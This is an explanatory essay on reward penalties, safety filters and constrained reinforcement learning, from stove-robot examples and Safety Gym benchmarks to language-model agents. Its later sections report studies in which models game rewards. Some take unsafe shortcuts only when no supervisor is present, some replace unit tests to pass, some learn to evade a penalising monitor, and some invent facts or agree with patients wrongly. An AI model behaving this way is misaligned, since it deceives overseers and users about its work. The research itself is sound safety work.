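On the easier of two peg-in-hole tasks, the full method reached 100 per cent success after 8 minutes of training. Without the reward shaping, it was at 92 per cent after 30 minutes and still needed regular help, so even a tiny penalty helped alongside the interventions. Copying the person's corrections mattered far more, since success reached only 20 per cent without it. The penalty is only partly a safety penalty, because people stepped in to prevent ordinary failures as well as damage.

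### When one of the two is redundant

If the block is perfect and permanent, an attempt penalty cannot prevent any further violations. It may still be useful because it can speed up learning, make movements smoother or restore the missing gradient, as it did for the A2C pendulum. But the designer should check that the penalty raises the task return, since it lowered the return in several of Markgraf and colleagues' tests.

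The block is redundant once the agent has learned not to attempt anything unsafe, has stopped learning, and will meet only situations like those in training. It may add little even well before then, as in Yang and colleagues' obstacle-filled room.

A penalty and a block complement each other best when neither is reliable. Suppose the kitchen filter misses one attempt in 20. A robot that tries to walk away from the burner at every dinner leaves it on once in 20 dinners. If a penalty reduces the attempts to one dinner in 10, the burner stays on once in 200 dinners. That calculation assumes the misses are random. If the filter misses every exit through the back door and the penalty relies on the same sensor, the robot loses reward only for leaving by the front door. Leaving by the back still earns the careless route's 0.904, so the robot would have a reason to do so at every dinner.

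## Keeping the safety cost separate from the reward

To choose a penalty, a designer has to decide how many dinners would offset one lit burner. Most people would find it easier to say how often they could tolerate a lit burner, such as at one dinner in 20. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets that limit and the training program calculates the penalty.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the difference between ordinary and constrained training with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary training, the designer picks the fine at the start and never changes it. If trips pay well enough, the car may earn most by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In constrained training, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the program raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

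### A penalty that changes during training

The program keeps two totals for each episode: the return from the task, and a safety cost that counts unsafe events. Let J_R(π) and J_C(π) be the averages of these totals under a policy π. The agent should then solve

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where d is the designer's limit. A common approach, the Lagrangian method, combines the two totals with a multiplier λ:

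$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

While λ stays fixed, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the agent is simply training with a safety penalty of λ per unit of cost. After each round of training, the program compares the measured cost with the limit and adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\}$$

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises if the cost is over the limit and falls if it is under.

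For the stove, let each dinner with a forgotten burner cost 1, and let d = 0.05. Leaving the burner on earns the robot 0.018 more, so the robot switches it off once λ exceeds 0.018. (The earlier minimum penalty was 0.0199 because that penalty was discounted and this cost isn't.) With η = 0.01, and a robot that finds the best policy in every round, the first three updates are:

| Round | Multiplier | Forgotten burners per dinner | Cost minus limit | New multiplier |
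|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.0095 |
| 2 | 0.0095 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.0185 |

The multiplier then keeps falling by 0.0005 per round. By round 6 it is 0.0175, so the robot forgets the burner at every dinner again and the next update raises the multiplier to 0.027. After that, the robot is careless in one round in every 20. Its average cost is exactly 0.05, but when training stops, its policy is either always careful or always careless. Real agents change their policies more gradually, though their costs can still swing around the limit.

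Under this limit, a robot that leaves the burner on at one dinner in 20 earns a reward of 0.8873, slightly more than the 0.8864 it would earn by always switching it off. The agent therefore has a reason to leave the burner on as often as the limit allows.

The limit may also be impossible to meet without doing less of the task. With the sticky knob, even a careful robot leaves the burner on at one dinner in ten, so it can meet a limit of 0.05 only by cooking every other day. The multiplier rises to about 8.9, where careful cooking earns no more than not cooking.

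### Separate signals in Safety Gym

OpenAI built Safety Gym so researchers could compare constrained methods on the same tasks. A simulated robot drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box in a cluttered space, and the layout changes every episode. At each step the environment returns the task reward and a separate safety cost, which is normally 1 if the robot did something unsafe and 0 otherwise.

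Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, extended this design with more robots and tasks. For the task of driving to a goal, Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* gives the progress reward at each step as

$$r_t = (D_{\text{last}} - D_{\text{now}})\,\beta$$

where D is the distance to the goal and β scales the reward. A robot that starts 2 metres away collects about 2β on the way, whether it drives through the hazards or around them. A detour costs it only time.

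The code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example* gives separate weights to the reward for progress toward the goal and the reward for reaching it. Setting the progress weight to zero leaves a sparse task reward. The safety cost stays the same because Safety-Gymnasium computes it from the objects in the scene, regardless of the reward function.

An experimenter can therefore switch the progress reward on or off, choose whether to subtract the cost from the reward, and add or remove a filter, while counting violations the same way. These options allow the four-way comparison of a safety measure under two rewards. Each kind of hazard also has its own cost signal, so an experimenter could train an agent to avoid dangerous areas and reserve the count of broken vases as an independent test.

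The standard tasks use only part of this flexibility. Every benchmark task in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), the paper that accompanied Safety Gym, has a progress reward. The results are therefore weak evidence about agents with a sparse reward.

Ray and colleagues allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps in each episode of 1,000. They trained each method three times on 18 tasks. The table shows averages, scaled so that plain PPO, which received no safety signal, scores 1:

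| Method | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods removed about 97 or 98 per cent of the excess cost, but kept only a quarter to a third of the return. CPO, which recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update, kept much more of the return but stayed well over the cost limit. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, PPO with a Lagrangian got no return on average, although plain PPO had learned to walk and reach goals.

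How much reward an agent loses under a constraint depends heavily on the task. When Ji and colleagues tested PPO with a Lagrangian on six tasks with a speed limit, its safety cost was 98 per cent lower than plain PPO's and its reward was 45 per cent lower. On their 20 navigation tasks, its reward was about 64 per cent lower on average, and it still exceeded the cost limit in six of them. A robot can obey a speed limit by slowing down, but in the navigation tasks the random layout of hazards makes the measured cost fluctuate from one update to the next.

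Ji and colleagues also found that the Lagrangian method's costs swung further above and below the limit than CPO's. A variant called PID reduced the swings. It sets the multiplier from the current excess and the cost's rate of change, as well as the accumulated excess.

### Soft and hard limits in HASARD

The Doom-based tasks in *HASARD* allow a direct comparison between a fixed penalty and an adjusted one. The researchers trained plain PPO, PPO with a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost, and PPO with a Lagrangian, along with several other methods, five times each. These are the rewards and costs on four of the six tasks, at the easiest level:

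| Task | No safety signal | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect weapons without overloading | 9.68 / 109.30 | 5.47 / 3.67 | 7.51 / 52.41 | 8.99 / 49.79 |
| Collect health items, avoid poison | 50.78 / 52.44 | 28.21 / 6.75 | 36.37 / 5.25 | 38.19 / 4.90 |
| Shoot targets, spare bystanders | 78.61 / 41.06 | 68.71 / 24.04 | 29.09 / 5.61 | 43.27 / 5.03 |
| Climb down a cave without falling | 243.42 / 475.62 | 237.72 / 0.69 | 147.24 / 44.96 | 231.53 / 43.91 |

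The costs at which the Lagrangian agents settled suggest that the limit was about 50 for the weapons and cave tasks and about 5 for the other two. Under the fixed penalty, killing a target in the shooting task adds 1 to the reward and killing a bystander subtracts 1. The agent therefore still gains from firing a rocket that kills two targets and a bystander, and its cost was nearly five times the limit. In the weapons task, the same penalty kept the cost far below the limit, and the agent gave up reward it could have earned within the limit.

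The cave is a good counterexample, because the fixed penalty beat the ordinary Lagrangian method there on both reward and cost. Climbing down carefully earns nearly as much as jumping, so the penalized agent lost little by avoiding almost every fall. The Lagrangian agent had no incentive to reduce its cost much below the limit of 50. The constraint itself can't explain that agent's lower reward, because the PID version had the same limit and earned 231.53. The PID version also beat the ordinary Lagrangian method on both measures in all six tasks at this level, so how the multiplier is adjusted seems to matter a great deal.

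#### When any violation is too many

The hard version of *HASARD* sets the limit to zero. A violation either ends the episode or wipes out most of the agent's progress. The average rewards were:

| Task | No safety signal | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect weapons | 13.97 | 5.19 | 0.01 |
| Collect items among lava | 15.47 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| Collect health items | 18.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
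| Shoot targets | 10.12 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Climb down a cave | 38.40 | 37.00 | 194.40 |
| Detonate barrels | 3.73 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

The Lagrangian agent earned almost nothing in five of the six tasks, and the agent with the fixed penalty did little better in four. Both mostly did nothing. The researchers suggest starting with a looser limit and tightening it to zero, but leave this for future work.

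The cave was the exception for the Lagrangian agent, which learned to walk down to the bottom. Each agent without a Lagrangian jumped, collected a reward of about 37 for the drop, and ended its episode with a cost of 10. With a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost, that jump still earns a net reward of 27. Once a multiplier passes about 3.7, jumping is worse than standing still, which probably pushed the Lagrangian agent toward another way down. The layout also helped, because each stair is a drop of 24 units, which earns 1.2, and falls cause damage only above 96 units. Even a very cautious agent therefore earned some reward from its first step.

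In the weapons task, plain PPO became fairly safe without a safety signal. An overloaded agent drops everything it is carrying, so the agent learned to avoid picking up heavy weapons. Each overload adds 10 to the cost, so the agent's average cost of 0.70 per episode means about one overload every 14 episodes.

### Aiming for no violations at all

A limit of zero causes a problem for the Lagrangian method because the measured cost can never be below it. *SB-TRPO* points out that the multiplier can then only rise, so the result depends heavily on the multiplier's initial value. With the sticky knob, a limit of zero and η = 0.01, the multiplier would grow by 0.001 per round for as long as the robot cooked carefully. The robot would cook for nearly 9,000 rounds and then stop for good, so whether the trained robot cooked or stayed idle would depend on when training ended.

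CPO has a different problem. Whenever its policy is over the limit, it ignores the task and makes the largest cut in cost that one small policy change allows. With a zero limit it can spend most of its training this way. SB-TRPO, the method that gives the paper its name, requires only a fraction of that cut at each update:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le J_C(\pi_{\text{old}}) - b\,\bigl(J_C(\pi_{\text{old}}) - J_C^{\min}\bigr)$$

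Here J_C^min is the lowest cost that one update can reach, and b is a setting between 0 and 1, which the researchers fixed at 0.75. Suppose the robot forgets the burner at 80 per cent of dinners and one update could cut this to 60 per cent. The method sets a target of 65 per cent and uses any remaining freedom in the update to improve the cooking.

The researchers compared it with ten constrained methods on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, mostly at the hardest level, all with a limit of zero and five runs each. They report the share of episodes without a single violation, and a "safe reward", which is the average return when every episode with a violation scores 0:

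| Task | SB-TRPO | TRPO with a Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 99% / 7.5 | 81% / 11 | 99% / 0.96 |
| Point robot, push a box | 79% / 0.33 | 78% / −0.49 | 77% / −1.2 |
| Car, push a box | 71% / 0.38 | 89% / −0.19 | 93% / −1.3 |
| Point robot, reach goals | 68% / 1.6 | 79% / 0.09 | 86% / −1.3 |
| Car, reach goals | 66% / 1.4 | 75% / 0.23 | 82% / −0.73 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 100% / 860 | 60% / 72 | 100% / 880 |
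| Swimmer, speed limit | 98% / 48 | 33% / 1.3 | 99% / −3.8 |

SB-TRPO came close to zero violations on the circle and speed-limit tasks, but 21 to 34 per cent of its episodes on the pushing and goal tasks still contained at least one. CPO was safer on three of those four tasks, but its reward was negative on each. Since these tasks reward progress, a negative score suggests that the robot often moved away from its target.

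Even SB-TRPO sacrificed reward for safety. On the point robot's goal task, a less cautious method called CUP earned an average return of 7.2 with a cost of 110 per episode, while SB-TRPO earned 2.4 with a cost of 18. On the hopper task, CUP earned 1,400 with violations in 28 per cent of episodes, while SB-TRPO earned 860 with almost no violations. The designer can adjust this trade-off by changing b. Higher values produced safer agents that earned less reward, and the trade-off was nearly linear.

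The researchers retrained the other methods with a looser limit of 15. On the circle and speed-limit tasks, the agents used the extra allowance but earned little more reward. On the harder tasks, their rewards rose modestly and they became less safe.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) also found in *SafeDreamer* that Lagrangian methods struggle when the cost limit is near zero, which they attribute to inaccurate predictions of future cost. Their agent learns a model of its environment and tries out sequences of actions in it before moving. If enough sequences have a predicted cost below the limit, the agent chooses among those by reward. Otherwise it looks for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost. They report nearly zero cost on various Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including some where the agent sees only camera images.

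### Choosing a limit instead of a penalty

The best argument for a constraint is that its limit has a clear meaning to the designer. Ray and colleagues point out that nobody can tell which penalty will produce a desired level of safety without training the agent. The right penalty also depends on the scale of the reward. If the designer doubled the reward for dinner, the penalty would have to double to have the same effect, but a limit of "one burner in 20 dinners" would mean the same as before. The limit also works in practice, at least when it isn't zero. *HASARD* varied the limit, and the Lagrangian agent's costs rose and fell with it.

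The claim that constraints remove hand tuning is weaker. The designer no longer picks the penalty, but still has to pick its starting value and how fast it changes (η). With η = 0.0001, the multiplier would take 190 rounds to grow large enough to stop the stove robot from leaving the burner on. With η = 1, it would jump to 0.95 after one round. At that level, a skilled cook would still find cooking worthwhile, but a beginner would avoid it. Ray and colleagues tuned such settings by hand for each type of algorithm. The Minmax penalty in *ROSARL* also removes the need to pick a number, but it doesn't let the designer set a target accident rate.

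A limit on the average also permits very uneven behaviour. A robot could meet the stove limit by being careful in 19 kitchens and leaving the burner on every evening in the twentieth. Researchers can instead limit the chance of a bad episode, or the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes, as McCarthy and colleagues did when they tested ORAC in a maze with a hidden guard. These limits are better suited to the stove example, but the agent has to estimate rare outcomes to meet them.

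The limit also doesn't protect anyone during training. In the stove example, the multiplier starts at zero, and the robot leaves the burner on at every dinner for two rounds before the penalty is large enough to stop it. Ray and colleagues note that standard algorithms that don't store past experience have to keep having accidents to learn about them. They therefore recommend reporting the average cost over all of training alongside the cost of the finished agent. The Lagrangian agents in Safety Gym still had about a quarter of plain PPO's average cost over training.

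Rare violations are a problem for every method here. In *SB-TRPO*'s goal tasks, each update uses about 20 episodes. If an agent has an accident in 1 per cent of episodes, about 82 per cent of its updates will include no accident and so teach it nothing about safety. The paper names sparse costs as one likely reason no method became nearly perfect on the harder tasks, and it recommends adding safeguards when the agent is in use. A filter could catch the accidents that are too rare to learn from, if it can recognise them.

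Someone also has to write the cost function, so critics object that constraints only move the problem of describing good behaviour from one function to another. Ray and colleagues reply that "don'ts" carry over between tasks better than "dos". A rule against hitting people, for example, applies whatever the robot is building. They offer this as a conjecture and don't test it in their experiments.

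## Task-only rewards and penalties for language-model agents

Most of the agents discussed so far started training by moving at random. A language model starts with a great deal of knowledge about kitchens, code and games, and may well serve dinner on its first attempt, so it mostly avoids collecting hundreds of penalties before its first success. But it also starts with a usual way of doing the task. If that way leaves the burner on, the model still receives the full task-only reward from the first episode and may never try anything else.

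Developers commonly give such a model one reward, at the end of each attempt. As in Li and Shi's experiments, training then compares several attempts at the same task. GRPO, a widely used method, scores each attempt like this:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and A_i is its advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

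Suppose a model makes four attempts at cooking dinner. Two leave the burner on and receive a reward of 0.904, and two switch it off and receive 0.886. Subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the attempts that left the burner on an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The advantages would be the same if two attempts had served dinner and two had failed completely, even though the rewards here differ by only 2 per cent. A penalty of 0.05 for leaving the burner on would reverse the signs of the advantages without changing their size.

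If all four attempts leave the burner on, however, they all get the same reward as one another, with or without the penalty, so the model learns nothing about the stove. A competent model that rarely varies its approach will produce many groups of attempts like this.

### The gridworlds as text

Çağatan and Zhao first tried their text gridworlds on four models that had no training on the grids: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, and two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which ("Thinking") reasons at length before each move. The prompt showed the grid, the agent's symbol and the four possible moves, but did not mention the goal, the rewards or the hazards. Each pair of figures gives the average visible reward, then the hidden score, which includes safety:

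| Model | Absent supervisor | Box in the way | Boat race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 / 0.4 | 37.4 / 28.5 | −19.0 / −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 / 13.4 | 41.2 / 34.8 | 9.4 / 12.7 |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 22.5 / 5.4 | 42.4 / 34.1 | −19.9 / −9.1 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 25.8 / 12.3 | 32.3 / 22.8 | 24.1 / 48.4 |

In the supervisor grid, the visible reward leaves out the shortcut's penalty of 30 in the unsupervised half of episodes. A model that took the shortcut in all of those episodes would therefore show an average gap of about 15 between its visible reward and its hidden score. The gaps run from 13.5 to 17.1, so all four models must have taken the shortcut in nearly every unsupervised episode. In the box grid, the gaps run from 6.4 to 9.5 out of a possible 10, so the box usually ended up in a corner or against a wall. Çağatan and Zhao don't count these box-grid gaps as large, but they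 are close to the maximum possible.

These results are weak evidence about rewards because the untrained models had no information about the tile's penalty. They also crossed the tile when the supervisor was present, which looks more like ignorance of the rule than an attempt to exploit it. Çağatan and Zhao tested a related objection by telling Qwen3 Instruct to complete laps in the boat race. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still well below the 48.4 that Qwen3 Thinking reached without that instruction. A model can also get a good hidden score by accident. In a grid with an off switch, Qwen3 Thinking scored well because it mistook the interruption tile for something to collect and moved directly onto it.

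#### Training widened the gap

Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, the models scored between −47 and −63 on both the visible reward and the hidden score in the supervisor grid. After training, two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 on the visible reward and 10 on the hidden score. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25.

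The gap therefore grew from a few points to about 15. A model that takes the shortcut in every unsupervised episode has a gap of 15. The hidden score also improved a lot, because it counts reaching the goal as well as safety. The models learned to reach the goal but still took the unsafe route whenever it carried no penalty.

The largest model earned close to the maximum visible reward. It could hardly have done so while losing 30 in every supervised episode, so it had probably learned to go around the tile when the supervisor was present. If so, the penalty worked in the episodes where it applied.

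Çağatan and Zhao attribute the problem to the models' early competence. When a model heads straight for the goal, that attempt scores higher than the more erratic ones in its group, so GRPO reinforces it before the model has found a safe alternative. The researchers tried comparing individual steps instead of whole episodes, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves, and a bonus for varied output, but none of these solved the problem.

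Poor exploration can't be the whole explanation. A model that had explored every square of the supervisor grid would still take the shortcut when unsupervised, because the shortcut earns more visible reward. The boat race has a similar flaw, since its visible reward barely separates strategies with very different hidden scores. The trained 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models moved back and forth over one arrow tile for a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score of about 0, while Qwen3 Thinking completed proper laps for a visible reward of about 24 and a hidden score of about 48. Training the models with the tile penalty in every episode would be a more direct test, but Çağatan and Zhao did not do this.

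Island Navigation is a clearer case of poor exploration. The agent loses 1 point per step, and most of the models mistook the water for the goal. An agent that drowns after three steps loses 3 points, while one that wanders until the 50-step limit loses 50, so training favoured drowning. A drowning penalty above 47 points would make wandering score better than drowning, but wandering doesn't get the agent to the goal either. One run with the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but the others did not do so reliably.

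### Partial credit for code

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran a more realistic experiment, training Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems. The model received a reward of 3 for passing all the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. They left a loophole that let the model replace the tests with its own, so a wrong program could earn 3.5, the same as a correct one.

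Cheating differs from leaving a burner on because a robot that leaves the burner on still serves dinner, while a program that cheats doesn't do its task at all. A penalty for cheating therefore helps get the task done as well as enforcing a rule.

The researchers trained with ten seeds and no penalty for cheating, and all ten runs ended up with more cheating answers than correct ones. They then compared this all-or-nothing reward with a "dense" one, a progress reward that gives partial credit and has no penalty for cheating. Under the dense reward, a program that passes six of ten tests earns 1.8 for correctness instead of 0.

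Partial credit barely changed how much the models eventually cheated. Cheating became dominant slightly later, but the delay was not statistically significant. Wong and colleagues attribute the delay to the higher average reward in each group, which made the first successful cheats stand out less. Cheating still earned the full reward of 3, while an honest program that failed even one test earned less, so cheating remained the easiest way to get the highest reward.

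Using easier problems had a larger effect. The untrained model's success rate was 49 per cent on the easier set, compared with 20 per cent on the standard problems, and only six of ten runs on the easier set ended up cheating. Cheating also became dominant about 70 steps later on average, and training for twice as long barely changed the results. A likely reason is that a cheating attempt gains little when most other attempts in its group already pass.

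### Penalties from an imperfect detector

A designer who can't remove the loophole can add a detector that subtracts reward whenever it flags an answer as cheating. Detectors make mistakes, so the penalty will miss some cheats and hit some honest answers. Wong and colleagues simulated this by taking the true labels and flipping some of them at random. With a penalty of 3 and a detector that is right 90 per cent of the time, the expected rewards are

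$$\text{cheating: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$$

$$\text{trying: } 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

The 0.35 is the model's approximate success rate when cheating starts to spread, and the last term is the reward lost to false alarms. Trying yields more reward, and the models' performance after training against simulated detectors broadly matched these calculations.

The same arithmetic gives the smallest penalty that makes honesty pay. For a detector with accuracy a and a model that solves a share p of the problems, the penalty w must satisfy

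$$w > \frac{3(1 - p)}{2a - 1}$$

| Share of problems solved | 70% accurate detector | 90% accurate detector | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 35% | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 49% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The minimum penalty is lower when the detector is more accurate or the model is more capable. If the detector is only 50 per cent accurate, no penalty works, just as no penalty could help a robot whose stove knob always stuck. The first row shows that a penalty can be too small early in training and large enough later. When the model's success rate is 20 per cent, a penalty of 3 with a 90 per cent accurate detector only makes the expected rewards for cheating and trying equal.

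Models can also learn to evade a monitor that penalises them. Real detectors did worse than simulated ones, even though the simulated ones were no more accurate at the start.

#### How strong the penalty was

Wong and colleagues tried penalties of 1.5, 3 and 6 with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Before training, at its standard setting, the probe caught 51 per cent of cheats and wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of honest answers. At those rates and a 35 per cent success rate, the penalty would have to exceed about 4.7 for honesty to earn more reward than cheating on average.

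Weak penalties did not reduce cheating, and stronger ones suppressed it more often. But when the penalty was proportional to the probe's score instead of all-or-nothing, 40 per cent of runs at the strongest penalty, 6, ended up giving almost only wrong answers. A proportional penalty penalises nearly every answer, and in these runs the average penalty was close to the whole reward for a correct program. The reward for solving problems therefore had little influence on training.

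The arithmetic is only a rough guide. A more sensitive setting of the probe caught 88 per cent of cheats but wrongly flagged 40 per cent of honest answers. By the same arithmetic, cheating would still earn more net reward than honesty at a penalty of 3, but more sensitive detectors generally suppressed it better. Wong and colleagues recommend accepting more false alarms to catch more cheats.

#### Discarding cheats instead of penalising them

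Answers flagged by a detector can also be dropped from training, so that the model is neither rewarded nor penalized for them. The researchers tried this with perfect labels, and cheating still took over in four of ten runs. The labels counted an answer as cheating only if it replaced the tests and was also wrong. Correct programs that replaced the tests stayed in training and earned full reward, so the model learned from them to replace tests. A penalty based on the same labels wouldn't have affected those programs either, but it would have penalized replacing the tests whenever the program was wrong.

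#### Medical answers and biographies

Two further tasks used skewed rewards instead of a loophole in the code. In the first, the model answered patients' questions. It earned 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. In the second, it wrote short biographies, and the researchers doubled the weight on detail. The model learned to invent facts. After training, its average detail score was 0.96, compared with 0.37 under equal weights, but its accuracy score was 0.11 instead of 0.49.

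A basic penalty from a language-model judge did nothing to stop the model from inventing biographies. A more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging, and easier examples together cut the rate of invented biographies by 86 percentage points compared with no penalty, although accuracy recovered only to 0.32. Similar changes cut wrong agreement with patients by about 23 points. The experiments all used one small model that answered without reasoning first, so the right penalty sizes could be quite different for a larger model.

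### Learning from examples and comparisons

Researchers often train household agents without any reward. In imitation training, the model learns to reproduce demonstrations. If the stove is switched off in every demonstration, the model may copy that step, but nothing in the data marks leaving the stove on as a mistake. In preference training, the model sees a better and a worse response to the same situation and learns to make the better one relatively more likely. Researchers sometimes call the quantity this changes an "implicit reward", but no one sets a penalty for leaving the stove on, and the model doesn't learn by trying actions and receiving scores. These experiments can show that hazard signals help, but not how large a penalty should be.

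#### Comparing whole plans

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*, trained models to write step-by-step plans for a simulated home. Their method, Safe-Align, starts with a safe plan and has another language model turn it into an unsafe one. One of their example hazards is a stove left on after cooking. Training then minimises

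$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(R_{\text{safe}} - R_{\text{unsafe}} - m\bigr)$$

Each R is a scaled average of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the actions in a plan, σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and m is the margin by which the safe plan's R should exceed the other plan's. The two plans usually begin with the same actions, so the method gives those actions less weight and focuses on the point where the plans diverge.

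The table compares models after ordinary fine-tuning with models trained by Safe-Align. The last column multiplies the success rate by the share of successful plans that were safe:

| Model | Safe plans | Successful plans | Both safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 87.9% → 96.5% | 69.9% → 69.4% | 65.8% → 68.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.5% → 96.0% | 73.4% → 72.9% | 67.8% → 69.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% → 93.5% | 75.4% → 68.8% | 65.3% → 66.8% |

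The share of safe plans rose by 6.5 to 8.5 percentage points, but the share that were both safe and successful rose by only 1.5 to 2.5 points, so most of the additional safe plans failed at the task. The method still made successful plans safer, and all three models produced a larger share of safe plans than GPT-4 did with either of two prompting methods.

Hazards left at the end of a task were much more common than unsafe single actions, both before and after this training. Huang and colleagues suggest that models can avoid an obviously dangerous action but struggle with hazards that result from a long series of actions. But the counts also depend on how many rules of each kind the checker contains, so they don't prove that end-of-task hazards are harder to avoid.

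#### Comparing single decisions

A reward at the end of an episode suits the task better than it suits safety. Dinner depends on nearly every step, while the burner may depend on one. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SafeBranch*, therefore build each comparison around the step that caused the violation:

1. The agent attempts a household task, and the simulator detects a violation, such as a burner or sink left on.
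2. A second model, GPT-4o, finds the responsible step where necessary and writes a short hint.
3. The simulator returns to that step, and the agent uses the hint to choose a safe action.
4. The program removes the hint and stores the safe and unsafe actions as a pair.

The two actions share the same history, so the comparison isolates the safety decision. The agent, Qwen3-VL-32B, first trains briefly to imitate the safe actions and then trains on the pairs. After training, it works without GPT-4o.

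The researchers took 475 pairs from 78 tasks in IS-Bench, the benchmark with checks before and after risky actions, and tested the agent on 32 others. They also tested it on 138 variants with unfamiliar target objects:

| Training | Tasks completed, of 32 | Completed safely, of 32 | Completed safely, unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 1 | 4.8% |
| Imitation | 19 | 7 | 43.4% |
| Preferences between whole episodes | 21 | 0 | 7.5% |
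| Preferences between single decisions | 19 | 9 | 46.9% |

Training on preferences between whole episodes failed almost completely, because two episodes can differ in dozens of ways unrelated to the stove, and the preference doesn't identify which difference mattered. Comparing single decisions worked far better, but imitation achieved most of the same improvement. The two methods differed by only two tasks out of 32, and Lee and colleagues used the same 32 tasks to choose which version of each model to report. The large gain over the untrained agent is convincing, but the advantage over imitation is uncertain.

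The best agent completed ten tasks unsafely, and nine of them ended with a hazard present. The method also needs a simulator that can return exactly to an earlier step, which isn't possible in a real kitchen.

Lee and colleagues did not compare their method with constrained reinforcement learning because, they explain, they would have had to define a cost for each of the benchmark's varied hazards. Their method uses comparisons, so nobody has to decide how bad a lit burner is relative to a dirty plate, but it still relies on the benchmark's rules to detect both.

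### Greater skill without hazard signals

The robot models that became both more capable and more hazardous in *Look Before You Jump In* had learned from demonstrations without hazards. The test had 91 hazardous scenes. In one, the instruction was to put a tissue box on a stove whose burner was already lit. The scenes had no safe way to carry out the instruction, so the only correct response was not to do it. The share of hazardous episodes that ended in harm rose for all three fine-tuned models:

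| Robot model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 19.0% | 34.6% |
| π0 | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| OpenVLA | 1.1% | 11.0% |

This was imitation training, so it isn't evidence about task-only rewards, but neither method gives the model any signal that it should sometimes leave a task undone.

Twelve general-purpose models that controlled the robot through simple commands had a different problem, in that they often recognised risks but did not refuse the instructions. When the researchers asked directly whether an instruction was risky, ten models said yes for more than 87 per cent of the hazardous instructions. When they controlled the robot, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused in more than 70 per cent of episodes. GPT-6 Luna recognised 96 per cent of the risks and still caused harm in 63 per cent of episodes. In about half of the harmful episodes, the model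 never mentioned the victim or the hazard in its written thoughts.

For models like these, a penalty may only need to make the model consider what is dangerous while acting, rather than teach it what is dangerous. Without any training, a reminder in the prompt that the people and animals in the images were living beings cut harm from 37.4 to 30.4 per cent. No one has tested whether a penalty would do better than this modest improvement in these scenes.

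An agent can become more likely to carry out harmful instructions even if its weights never change. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents save notes from harmless tasks and look them up later. In a household test, the rate at which agents carried out harmful instructions rose from 21.2 to 29.0 per cent for GPT-4o and from 30.1 to 39.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate rose for all seven models they tested. Longer prompts don't explain the increase, because replacing the notes with extra instructions of the same length mostly left the rates close to where they started.

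The notes described how to finish tasks but not when to stop. When Zhao and colleagues added records of refusals, the agents became safer but also started to refuse harmless requests.
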